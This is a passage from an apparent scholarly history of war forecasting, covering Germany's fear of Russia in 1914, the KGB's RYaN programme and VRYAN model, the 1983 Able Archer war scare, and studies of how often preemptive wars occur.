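This fear gave German leaders a reason to fight only if they also expected war later, as some invented values show. Suppose they valued lasting peace at 100, a costly victory at 60 and defeat at 0, and gave themselves an even chance of winning in 1914 but only one chance in five after 1917. Fighting at once was worth 30. Waiting was worth 100 if war never came and 12 if it did. They should have fought at once only if they thought a later war more than about 80 percent likely. Russia's growth alone would not have been enough. They also had to think it very likely that Russia would use its strength against them, and Schuker notes that they had no intelligence that it would. Jervis, who introduced the forum, still thinks the fear was reasonable.

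If this reading is right, expectations explain much of why war broke out in 1914. Germany expected war with Russia in 1917, and by acting on that forecast it brought the war on three years earlier. Its actions also fulfilled French and Russian forecasts of a German attack.

The same values show how much German leaders would have had to want victory for aggression alone to cause the war. If victory had been worth 120 to them, because they wanted conquests as well as safety, the threshold would fall to about 53 percent. They would have attacked a Russia that they were certain would never attack them only if victory had been worth more than 200, twice as much as lasting peace. To support that, historians would need a German paper from before the crisis that treated continental war as desirable even if Russia stayed weak. Fischer looked for one for most of his career, and the closest he came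 was a memorandum written after the war had started. If aggression alone did cause the war, French and Russian leaders were right to expect a German attack, and their expectations affected only how well prepared they were.

Lebow's review of recent scholarship, *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?* (2014), suggests why the leaders themselves would not have sorted their motives this way. He finds that they exaggerated the constraints on themselves, the freedom of everyone else, and their own ability to predict events.

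Fear of Russia's future strength is the best supported of the three motives, and fear of a first strike helps explain the last week before the war. Neither fear was enough by itself to cause war, since Germany had reason for both in the winter of 1912–13 and still told Austria to wait.

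## The Soviet system for predicting a nuclear attack

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a programme to warn Moscow if the United States and its NATO allies were about to strike first. It was called RYaN, after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB tried to judge what its adversaries intended continuously and by a fixed method, whereas German and Russian officers in July 1914 had to judge each other's intentions from a few days of scattered reports.

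The name RYaN seems to have covered two separate efforts. KGB officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing an attack. In Moscow, analysts used a computer model called VRYAN (the V stands for "surprise") to compare Soviet and American power and judge when an attack might become tempting. Part of the dispute over whether RYaN worked comes from treating the two efforts as one.

### A hurried start

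According to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German intelligence files with commentaries, a KGB research institute began work on early warning in 1979. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman, announced the system, called RYaN, to a closed conference of senior officers in Moscow. He told them that Ronald Reagan's new administration was actively preparing for nuclear war. The conference's theme was to "allow no surprises" of any kind, and the East German notes also mention espionage, the economy, morale and the construction industry.

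*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that Andropov gave the planners until November 1981 to send the first requirements abroad, although they asked for more time. Some officers in the field thought the deadline had led to badly conceived questions. The KGB had always reported on American politics, but the board says the agency had never before been ordered to collect strategic military information of this kind.

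The best-known instructions reached the KGB's London station in February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later published them. He reproduced only the first page in Russian and gave the rest in English translation. KGB annual reports and files from Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and East Germany help to confirm that the programme existed much as he described it.

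The instructions set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where officials would shelter, how much blood was held in blood banks, and who made nuclear decisions and where. They were also to watch the heads of churches and banks. Moscow assumed that a strike would come seven to ten days after NATO's preliminary decision, and that NATO's nuclear consultations were probably one stage of preparing for it.

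The KGB required residencies to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing, which it had never done before. This was sensible for forecasting, because a headquarters that hears only about suspicious events cannot tell how unusual they are. But NATO could have decided on an attack and carried it out within seven to ten days, between two routine reports. The London residency also sent urgent cables outside the schedule.

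### The catalogue of signs

By October 1983 the KGB's institute had filled seven binders with possible warning indicators, and by 1986 it had turned these into a catalogue of 292. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, takes examples from an East German copy of the catalogue.

| Field | Signs to report |
|---|---|
| Political | Unusually full parking lots at the White House, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, several former presidents arriving in Washington |
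| Military | Extra maintenance on nuclear missiles, protective suits for troops, troops moving in commandeered civilian vehicles |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering Warsaw Pact countries, embassies destroying documents |
| Civil defence | Spot checks on fallout shelters, large blood drives, museums closing to remove their exhibits |
| Economic | Large transfers of assets to banks in neutral countries, mass slaughter of livestock |

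The KGB had no agent who could report an American decision to attack as it happened, so its officers had to watch for the decision's visible effects. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who comments on the files in Schaefer and colleagues, thinks this method suited an earlier age, when states needed weeks to mobilize. About a third of American strategic nuclear forces were always on alert and the rest could be ready at short notice, so a president planning a surprise strike had no reason to make preparations such as slaughtering cattle first. Fischer suspects that some of the signs the KGB watched for described how the Warsaw Pact itself would prepare for war.

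Nate Jones, a specialist in nuclear history, finds the full catalogue more rational than the extracts Gordievsky published. For example, the watchers had identified the two aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. American agencies were drawing up their own warning list at the time.

The larger difficulty was interpreting the signs together. In 1986 the East German foreign intelligence service reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree. If each of those 226 had a 5 percent chance of appearing in any ordinary fortnight, about 11 would appear every fortnight on average, even if nobody was planning a war. To use the catalogue, an officer would need to know how many signs were normal and which mattered most. Fischer found no ranking, no numerical weights, and no number of signs that would count as a prediction of war.

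Even good intelligence did not settle Moscow's doubts. The KGB and East German intelligence had well-placed agents inside NATO headquarters who reported in detail on its arrangements for managing a crisis. These were designed to warn of a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defence, but the two services concluded that NATO could also use them to launch an attack, much as Surland's staff concluded about Norland's bridges.

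### The vicious circle

Gordievsky called the programme "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow required its officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, none of the London officers who reported on politics and worked on RYaN believed that an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and they suspected that the residency's own alarmist reports were partly to blame. The residency kept sending reports anyway. In March 1984 the chief had an officer cable Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base west of London. The cable was marked as strategically important. The same month a junior officer sent an urgent message after hearing a BBC report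 on cruise missiles.

Another officer reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of warning signs. Moscow singled out the report for praise, which gave ambitious officers a reason to send more like it. Even so, the residency often missed its fortnightly reports and Moscow had to send reminders.

KGB reports from abroad customarily left out their exact sources, which could lead analysts to greatly overestimate the chance of an attack. Suppose Moscow puts the chance of an attack in the coming weeks at 1 percent, and a certain kind of missile movement is nine times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary month. One report of the movement should raise the estimate to about 8 percent. Now suppose three residencies read about the same movement in the same newspaper, and each sends a cable without naming the paper. An analyst who mistakes the cables for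 three independent observations will raise the estimate to 8 percent, then 45, then 88. The final estimate is above the 57 percent threshold past which a government in the burglar game struck first.

A blood drive should hardly have changed the estimate, since hospitals also need blood in peacetime. The figures are invented, and no document shows anyone in Moscow calculating this way. But the example shows how headquarters could become badly misinformed even if every officer's report was true.

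There is better evidence of what the KGB's London residency reported than of how its reports affected Soviet leaders. The board calls the process a "self-reinforcing cycle", but nearly all its examples come from the London residency, where Gordievsky served. There is some sign that Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, read the reports closely. In September 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that Andropov was spending half of each day of his holiday reading intelligence. But nobody has shown that a RYaN report changed any of his decisions.

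In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, one of Kryuchkov's deputies, told Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, that they had to avoid being deceived by the indicators. Wolf noted that someone would have to keep checking whether a given development really was a crisis. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, remembered the programme as window dressing. He said it came down to regular reports that some country or other did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. If he was right, officers were eventually following the requirement to report even when nothing had happened, and the cycle of alarming reports had stopped.

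### A score for the balance of power

The computer model dealt with a danger that would build more slowly. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to measure the overall balance of power between the two sides, which Soviet writers called the correlation of forces. The KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer, and the Politburo approved the model.

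The model reportedly held about 40,000 weighted elements. Its designers chose them from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, with help from economists and soldiers, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month.

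| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning, according to the board's sources |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | The danger line |

Some KGB officers had at first expected Soviet technology to raise the score, but the score fell. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

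The next passage is partly redacted. The remaining text describes the Soviet Union launching a preemptive attack within a few weeks of falling below the 40 percent mark, but the redacted words may have specified who believed this or how sure he was. The study's summary, which is not redacted on this point, makes the milder claim that the model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had declined so far that a preemptive attack "might be justified".

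The board found no sign that the armed forces had tied the model to their operational plans, or that the Politburo had based contingency plans on the model's scores. It said it was unclear how much the model drove the Politburo's thinking. It suspected that the leaders, almost all trained as engineers, found a number produced by a computer persuasive, but it offered no document or remark to support this.

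### Where the prediction came from

According to the board, the model measured the strength of the two sides. The analysts who ran it assumed that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive overall superiority. They therefore saw any fall in the Soviet score as a sign that the danger of attack had risen, whatever American leaders intended.

Slow Soviet economic growth alone would have lowered the score. If it started at 60, and American power grew by 4 percent a year while Soviet power grew by 1 percent, the score would fall to 45 after about ten years and cross the danger line about four years later. This could happen without either government changing its plans or even thinking about the other.

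The KGB could have tested the assumption against history. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and kept a large lead for more than a decade afterwards, but it did not attack. The assumption also did not account for the Soviet forces that would survive a surprise attack. The board, drawing on American intelligence simulations that approximated the model, believed that Soviet forces caught by surprise could still have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans needed. A Soviet war planner would have considered that a disaster, but it still meant about 1,500 nuclear explosions. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, wrote in September 1983 that the defending side would always have enough left to retaliate, and that only suicidal people would gamble on striking first.

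Andropov seems to have doubted that the United States would attack. In July 1981, two months after he announced RYaN, he told Mielke that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. This is consistent with Fearon's bargaining model, in which a much stronger state can usually get what it wants by demanding it.

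In Levy's account of preventive war, a declining state is tempted to fight while it still can. The KGB's own figures showed the Soviet Union in decline, so it had the clearer motive to attack. If the blacked-out passage means what it appears to mean, the KGB intended the 40 percent line to mark the point at which Washington became dangerous to Moscow, but it marked the point at which Moscow became dangerous to Washington.

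### Was RYaN working in 1983?

The board saw RYaN as a major influence on how Soviet leaders viewed the danger of attack, and later writers have described it as the alarm that nearly set off a war during a NATO exercise in November 1983. Miles, using East German, Czechoslovak and Russian archives, concludes that the system was still far from operational at that time and little more than a research project.

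In October 1983 Kryuchkov told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". A research institute outside the KGB's operational departments did the work, and until early 1985 the documents regularly called RYaN a "problem" to be solved, not an operation. Officials were still arguing about which signs of an attack to include, and Mielke thought the draft list too narrow. There was also much doubt about using computers. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American computers had often mistaken flocks of geese or forest fires for a Soviet attack, and he saw no reason to trust Soviet ones more. Wolf called RYaN a burdensome waste of time, and Gordievsky himself later stressed that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously.

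These findings bear on RYaN's parts differently.

| | Collection programme | VRYAN model |
|---|---|---|
| What it was for | Noticing preparations for an attack | Measuring when superiority might tempt an attacker |
| Inputs | Warning indicators, 292 of them by 1986, with no known weights | About 40,000 weighted elements |
| Main evidence | KGB instructions, East German files, Gordievsky | The board's report, from sources that censors have removed |
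| State in late 1983 | Officers were reporting, but the catalogue and the computer analysis were unfinished | Running since the 1970s, according to the board |

Miles gives strong evidence that the catalogue was unfinished and that computers were meant to weigh the reports, but he does not show that officers abroad were idle. He accepts that the KGB sent instructions to some posts in February 1983, and the board dates the first instructions to 1982 or earlier. Moscow was requesting and receiving reports before it had a reliable way to judge them.

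The evidence on the scoring model is harder to reconcile. If the KGB had been running a model with 40,000 elements since the 1970s, it is odd that its officials were still discussing the use of computers in intelligence as a research question in the early 1980s. Perhaps there were two computer projects, one for the balance of power and one for warning signs. Gordievsky did report a large model that gave numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors, but he put it in the Ministry of Defence. In 1988 American analysts judged their information on RYaN and the model reliable but incomplete. The model probably existed in some form, but the information about its scores and danger line comes from reports whose sources nobody outside the American government can examine.

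The staff figures do not settle the question. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board counts about 200 people feeding data to the model and 50 officers whom the KGB assembled in early 1984 to process reports. The East German notes mention 300 posts and a new division of 50 officers, which they date to July 1984. Jones takes the 300 to be posts throughout the KGB, with the 50 coordinating them. Fischer thinks the division itself had 300 posts, of which the KGB had filled only 50. Either way, the two groups of 50 are probably the same people, and the 200 did different work. Both sources date the KGB's special unit for processing the reports to after November 1983, which supports Miles on that point.

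The programme kept growing after the fear had begun to fade. By the middle of 1984 officers in London and Moscow sensed that demands for reports were becoming a ritual, and in January 1985 a senior officer in Moscow answered a question about RYaN with an expletive. But the next month Mielke made early warning his ministry's absolute priority, and the KGB was still issuing monthly summaries in April 1989. The size of the programme is therefore a poor measure of how much the people running it feared an attack.

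An unfinished system could still do harm, because the circle Gordievsky described did not depend on the computer or the final catalogue. It required a headquarters that asked only about preparations for war, and officers abroad who found it easier to send a newspaper story than to say the question was bad. But a leader who knew the system was still being tested had good reason to wait for better evidence before acting on it.

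## How close the Able Archer exercise came to war in 1983

While the KGB was still arguing about which signs of an attack to count, NATO was preparing to station American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The missiles worried Moscow because they could reach Soviet targets so quickly. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet radars and satellites could by then give about 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States. Soviet planners calculated that the Pershing II would cut this to about eight minutes. The missile's actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources estimated it at 2,500.

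On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Later that month the KGB's Kryuchkov told Mielke, the East German security minister, that nobody would have fired if they had known the plane carried passengers, but that everything had indicated a spying mission.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was watching for American launches. A new satellite system reported one missile leaving the United States, then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was a false alarm, partly because he did not think anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

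Petrov's disbelief made sense only if an attack was unlikely to begin with. Suppose the satellites reported a launch in error on one night in a thousand and never missed a real one. An officer who thought the chance of attack that night was 1 in 100,000 should have put it at about 1 percent after the alarm. If he had started at 1 in 100, he should have put it at 91 percent. A programme such as RYaN could therefore do harm without issuing any warning, by raising officers' initial estimate of the chance of attack.

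### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO's headquarters staff practised requesting and passing on permission to use nuclear weapons. It was the last in a months-long series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge, during which the United States flew 19,000 troops to Europe, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a private research group in Washington that obtains secret government documents.

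In the 1983 script, as Miles describes it, the Soviet Union invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November its army crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO also used chemical weapons, then struck cities in Eastern Europe with nuclear weapons. When those strikes failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out nuclear attack. The staff played out the nuclear part from 7 to 11 November.

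For the 1983 exercise, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, according to a British intelligence summary of March 1984 quoted by the National Security Archive (2025). In earlier years the exercise had begun with NATO's forces already at General Alert, but in 1983 the staff sent messages that moved imaginary forces from normal readiness to General Alert in stages. Soviet listeners would have heard NATO moving towards war, possibly in messages they found harder to interpret than usual.

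The White House kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and other senior figures out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

American officers had themselves once mistaken a rehearsal for an attack, after someone put exercise tapes into the warning computer. On 9 November 1979 an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the president when the aide told him that other warning systems showed nothing.

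### The Soviet alert and Perroots's decision

The Soviet air force in East Germany raised its alert on the evening of 2 November, five days before NATO began to rehearse nuclear release. Leonard Perroots, then chief of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, described the alert in a January 1989 memorandum. Commanders staffed their headquarters around the clock and ordered each fighter-bomber regiment to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment in East Germany obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready.

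Perroots read a report of this on 5 November and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of their own aircraft. Perroots advised him to wait because there was too little evidence to justify it.

In December Perroots learned that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had gone on alert as well. The head of the Soviet air forces had ordered the alert, which included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

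The alert also seems to have caught NATO by surprise, as its warning system picked up almost nothing. Soviet air units in the region stopped flying for about a week, but nobody thought this odd because the pause ran into the 7 November holiday. The first warning sign anyone noticed came around 9 November, when photographs showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on alert at a base in East Germany.

Some accounts go further than this evidence. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reported that top Soviet leaders believed the exercise was a real attack and that crews loaded nuclear bombs onto several planes. Perroots's memorandum names the head of the air force but no political leader. His evidence of loading was one squadron's request to leave off a jamming device because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. His analysts inferred, perhaps correctly, that the squadron was loading weapons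 it had never carried before, but nobody reported seeing a bomb.

Perroots had interrupted the sequence by which an expectation of attack can lead to war. Soviet commanders had taken a precaution, and the next step would have been an American reaction. American bases were already simulating an alert for the exercise, so if Minter had armed real aircraft, Soviet observers would have seen real preparations alongside the simulated ones. Gordievsky later said that KGB analysts expected a Western attack to start from the stage of alert that NATO was simulating.

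With more information, Perroots might have made a worse decision, since a report of nuclear preparations in Poland is an obvious reason to arm one's own aircraft. The board concluded that he and the other officers in charge "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". Perroots worried that another officer in his position might choose differently, according to two American intelligence officials who reviewed his memorandum.

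### The American argument about Soviet fear

The first response in Washington was disbelief. Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's documentary history, records that Soviet propaganda had been warning Western Europeans for months that war might break out if they accepted the new missiles. American officials therefore had good reason to suspect that the alarm was part of the campaign. By the time the British ambassador raised the matter at the State Department, an intelligence officer there had prepared a sceptical briefing meant, in his words, to "discourage the British".

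In a joint estimate in May 1984, the American intelligence agencies said they believed strongly that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Their main argument was that Moscow had put only selected air units on alert in November 1983, so it could not have thought that an attack was possible. Fritz Ermarth, the CIA officer who wrote the estimate, later said that the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans".

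In June William Casey, the director of the CIA, disagreed in a memorandum to President Reagan. He listed domestic signs that the Soviet Union was preparing for war. The army had stopped sending trucks to help with the harvest, and factories that made farm tractors were switching to tanks. Casey argued that these steps were too costly to be mere bluster, which applies the logic of costly signals to fear instead of peaceful intentions. In August a second joint estimate covered most of the same evidence and repeated the first one's conclusion almost word for word, attributing the steps to long-standing plans.

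The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reopened the question after receiving Perroots's memorandum. In its February 1990 report, the board said the evidence had never supported the categorical conclusions that analysts reached in 1984. The analysts had assumed that Soviet units they knew nothing about were at normal readiness. Some intelligence officials told the board that a cautious government might well raise the readiness of only a few units, to prepare without increasing tension. The analysts had also admitted, deep in their text, that they did not know how Soviet leaders had assessed the exercise.

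The board cared more about how analysts should report on such a question than about who was right. It proposed that they give each plausible interpretation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. It called this comparative risk assessment and listed three interpretations of the Soviet behaviour. It gave no weights as numbers, so the numbers below are invented.

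| Interpretation | Chance that it is right | Harm if Washington wrongly rejects it | Chance times harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, to slow the American build-up and divide NATO | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| A by-product of a power struggle in the Kremlin | 25% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 15% | 100 | 15 |

An analyst who reports only the most likely interpretation will tell the president that the scare is propaganda, and will probably be right. But a president who sees the last column should still plan his exercises as if the fear were real. Given these harms, he should do so whenever he thinks there is more than about a 5 percent chance that the fear is real.

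The method's list leaves out the possibility that the Soviet Union was preparing an unprovoked attack, a weakness the board did not discuss. Wrongly rejecting that possibility would also be disastrous, and guarding against it would have meant arming the aircraft that Perroots left alone. The method favours restraint only if a planned Soviet attack was much less likely than Soviet fear of an attack. The 1984 estimates rejected both possibilities without comparing their likelihood. If the two were about equally likely, anyone choosing the weights would have to settle the old dispute between the spiral and deterrence models.

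### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

All of this evidence was collected by Western governments. Miles searched the archives of the former Warsaw Pact and found no sign that its leaders thought the exercise might hide an attack or considered striking first. Warsaw Pact intelligence officers had watched Able Archer in 1980 and 1981 and understood that it simulated the start of a nuclear war. When the alliance's defence ministers met in November 1983, they discussed the military superiority the West might soon have, but did not mention the possibility of a NATO first strike.

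Miles also relies on Andropov's remark to Mielke in July 1981 that Washington was preparing for war but unwilling to start one. Andropov reasoned that the Americans "are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them." But he said this more than two years before the exercise, and much had gone wrong in between. In June 1983 he warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that war might come through miscalculation. A leader who fears miscalculation does not necessarily expect an attack, and he has good reason to be slow to act on an alarm.

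The claim that the exercise nearly started a war rests heavily on Gordievsky. He remembered Moscow sending urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. None of the KGB documents he published connects RYaN with the exercise. The memoirs of Soviet officials do not mention Able Archer either, and several describe the shooting down of the Korean airliner as the most dangerous moment of the period.

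Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the exercise, explains that the memoirs do not mention Able Archer because Soviet officers knew the manoeuvres as Autumn Forge. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer of the Soviet general staff, told an interviewer that he did not remember Able Archer, but that "the most dangerous military exercises were Autumn Forge and Reforger". Reforger was the airlift of American troops. His answer makes the missing name much weaker evidence that Soviet officers were calm, though it does not show that they expected an attack that November.

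Jones debated the point in 2017 with Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, in an exchange of letters published as *War Scare* (Jones and Barrass 2017). Jones cited Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, who said in 2015 the Soviets had been completely convinced that the exercise was cover for a nuclear strike. Barrass thought Rupp's claim should be taken with "a good pinch of salt". He did not think Andropov, his defence minister or the general staff had expected a first strike.

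Barrass's best argument is that the first Pershing II missiles became operational only in December, the month after the exercise. Soviet planners thought that a surprise attack would begin with these missiles, because they would reach their targets fastest. Anyone in Moscow who knew the missiles were not yet operational had a strong reason to think that NATO would not attack in November. But the same reasoning would have made the next year's exercise more frightening.

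The two men also disagreed about whether NATO troops had rehearsed in the field. Jones cited an American sergeant who remembered moving missiles into the woods near Ulm. Barrass replied that the sergeant gave no date, and that the missiles would have been older Pershings, which could not reach the Soviet Union.

Some documents published since then support Jones. The National Security Archive has posted a Soviet general staff article from February 1984, which complained that NATO's 1983 exercises had been so realistic that they were hard to tell from preparations for large-scale aggression. The article shows that the general staff took the problem seriously, though armies also make such complaints to get larger budgets.

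A CIA paper that the Archive first published in 2025 found that Soviet doctrine had "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". It also found that the Pershing II gave Moscow a further incentive to strike first once it judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has found evidence that Moscow made that judgment, and the paper said it was unclear how far the war scare reflected real fear.

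The air force alert is compatible with both accounts. A general staff that thought an attack very unlikely might still have kept some bombers ready during an exercise that rehearsed one, since doing so took little effort. If so, the danger in November 1983 was that a further incident, such as another false satellite alarm like Petrov's or an American counter-alert, would reach commanders whose aircraft were already armed. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, a favourable review of Miles's article, separates the question of how unstable the situation was from the question of how strong a trigger Able Archer was. Miles has shown that it was a weak trigger. Torigian thinks Petrov's alarm may reveal more about how stable the situation was, because it did present somebody with an apparent attack.

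### What the scare did to Reagan

On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were paranoid about being attacked, and that the Americans should assure them that nobody in Washington meant to attack. Despite the timing, he was probably responding to the general talk of war from Moscow rather than to Able Archer. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, could not remember hearing about the exercise at the time, and the president's daily intelligence briefings did not mention it.

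In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech on relations with the Soviet Union. McFarlane said in 1988 that the speech was a step in a long-planned shift from building up American strength to negotiating, and that the war scare had not caused it. He recalled Reagan thinking that the Soviets were either paranoid "in strange ways we could not let bother us" or pretending to be afraid. The National Security Archive regards Reagan's diary as contradicting McFarlane. The diary shows that Reagan took the Soviet fear seriously in November, but he could have done so and still been following an earlier plan.

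In March Reagan was still unsure, and asked Arthur Hartman, his ambassador in Moscow, whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether the "huffing and puffing" was propaganda. No record of Hartman's answer has turned up. Casey's memorandum surprised Reagan in June. He wrote in his memoirs that he had come to realise that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike.

The scare somewhat changed how officials thought about exercises. In early 1984 some officials suggested warning Moscow before future nuclear rehearsals. Colin Powell, then an assistant to the defence secretary, cautioned that a worldwide nuclear exercise planned for that year could look like an intention to use the weapons. Even the 1986 Stockholm rules on advance notice of military exercises did not cover rehearsals by headquarters staff.

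Torigian suggests that Reagan's belief in the scare mattered whether or not the scare was real, because it helped persuade him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow. If this is right, the belief worked much like a self-defeating forecast, because Reagan came to think that Soviet fear might lead to war and tried to reduce that fear.

### The records that would decide it

Both sides of the argument accept that some Soviet air units went on alert on 2 November, that American forces did not respond in kind, and that the Soviet alert soon ended. Barrass adds that the general staff set the date. The two sides disagree about why the general staff gave the order, and whether anyone above it knew or cared. The answers are probably in archives that historians cannot use.

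| Missing record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The Soviet general staff's order for the alert, and the reports that prompted it | Whether commanders feared an attack or were taking a routine precaution |
| Papers of the Politburo and Defence Council from November 1983 | Whether political leaders knew of the alert or discussed striking first |
| KGB and military intelligence reports on the exercise, including the telegrams Gordievsky remembered | Whether Moscow warned its officers of an attack, and whether headquarters believed the warning |
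| The censored passages of the board's 1990 report | Whether other Soviet forces also went on alert |

Jones expects further document releases to make the episode look more dangerous. Barrass thinks the censored passages mostly protect intelligence sources. The American record has become less open. The State Department published Perroots's memorandum in its official history in 2021. After a court ruled in 2024 that the CIA need not release the original, the department deleted the memorandum and the rest of a 15-page appendix. The National Security Archive posted copies in November 2025.

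The text of the alert order would be the most useful of these records. If the general staff told the air force to stand ready until the exercise ended, Miles's account would almost certainly be right. If it told pilots to take off once NATO's messages reached a particular stage, then Soviet commanders had tied a nuclear strike to the scripted messages of an exercise, and Jones would have the stronger case.

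## How often expected attacks have started wars

To find out how often fear of attack leads to war, scholars have gone through lists of wars and asked why each one began. The Soviet alert of 1983 cannot show this, because no war followed it.

The best-known count is by the American political scientist Dan Reiter. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) he examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He called a war preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack soon. Three wars, or about one in 22, met this definition: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

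The word "mainly" keeps the number low by excluding wars in which fear was only a secondary motive. The test would also exclude the war between Norland and Surland, in which both governments called up reservists out of fear and then started fighting by accident, because neither attacked in order to be first. So Reiter's count measures one way an expectation can cause a war, probably the most direct one.

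According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, some scholars think alliance commitments mattered more than fear of a first strike in July 1914, which would leave only two cases on Reiter's list. Van Evera thinks the list is too short. He adds that preemptive wars have been devastating and could happen again, so their rarity is not very reassuring. The First World War alone killed some nine million soldiers.

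Historians also dispute the Chinese case. In early October 1950, as American troops approached the 38th parallel, which divided the two Koreas, China warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would intervene if they crossed it. American officials thought this was a bluff. China's leaders feared that the Americans would go on to attack China, though President Truman did not intend to. Chinese troops entered Korea later that month. But some historians think Mao Zedong also wanted to spread revolution in Asia and would have intervened even if he had felt safer.

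### Why governments seldom strike first

Reiter gives mostly political reasons for the small number of such wars. Leaders know that a crisis can push them towards a preemptive attack, so they use diplomacy to avoid wars they would rather not fight. A government that strikes first also looks like the aggressor and may lose the allies it needs. RAND adds that leaders planning an attack try to hide it, so their victims seldom get a clear warning.

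Israel had a warning on the morning of 6 October 1973, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Elazar, the chief of staff, asked for permission to bomb Syria first. Golda Meir knew that striking first would help, but she refused because she thought the United States would be less willing to support Israel if it fired the first shot.

RAND lists eight wars between major powers since 1792 that one side began at least partly to prevent its own decline, including Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941. But governments have also passed up opportunities for preventive war. American leaders rejected one against the Soviet Union in the first decade of the Cold War, and RAND found that many opponents spoke more about its immorality than about its cost. In an earlier article on such "windows of opportunity", Lebow found that by the logic of preventive war Germany should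 have attacked Russia well before 1914. He thought domestic politics and concern for Germany's reputation held its leaders back.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, arrived at a much larger figure. His best estimate was that 29 percent of 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23 wars, were preemptive or preventive. He used databases that record who started each war and whether each side wanted to change the existing order, and he counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with that order attacked one that was not. Depending on the coding rules, the share ranged from 19 to 33 percent.

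The gap between Reiter's three wars and Lindley's 23 comes mostly from their definitions. Lindley's databases do not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. His rule also infers a motive from a state's general aims, but a contented state might attack to rescue an ally, and a state that wants more territory might also be afraid, as Germany was in 1914. The attackers in his preemptive and preventive wars were on average less than half as powerful as the states they attacked, which he takes as a sign of desperation. States that attacked to change the existing order were usually at least twice as strong as their victims.

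### The false report of May 1967

Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of a preemptive war. The crisis that led to it began with a false report that Israel was about to attack Syria.

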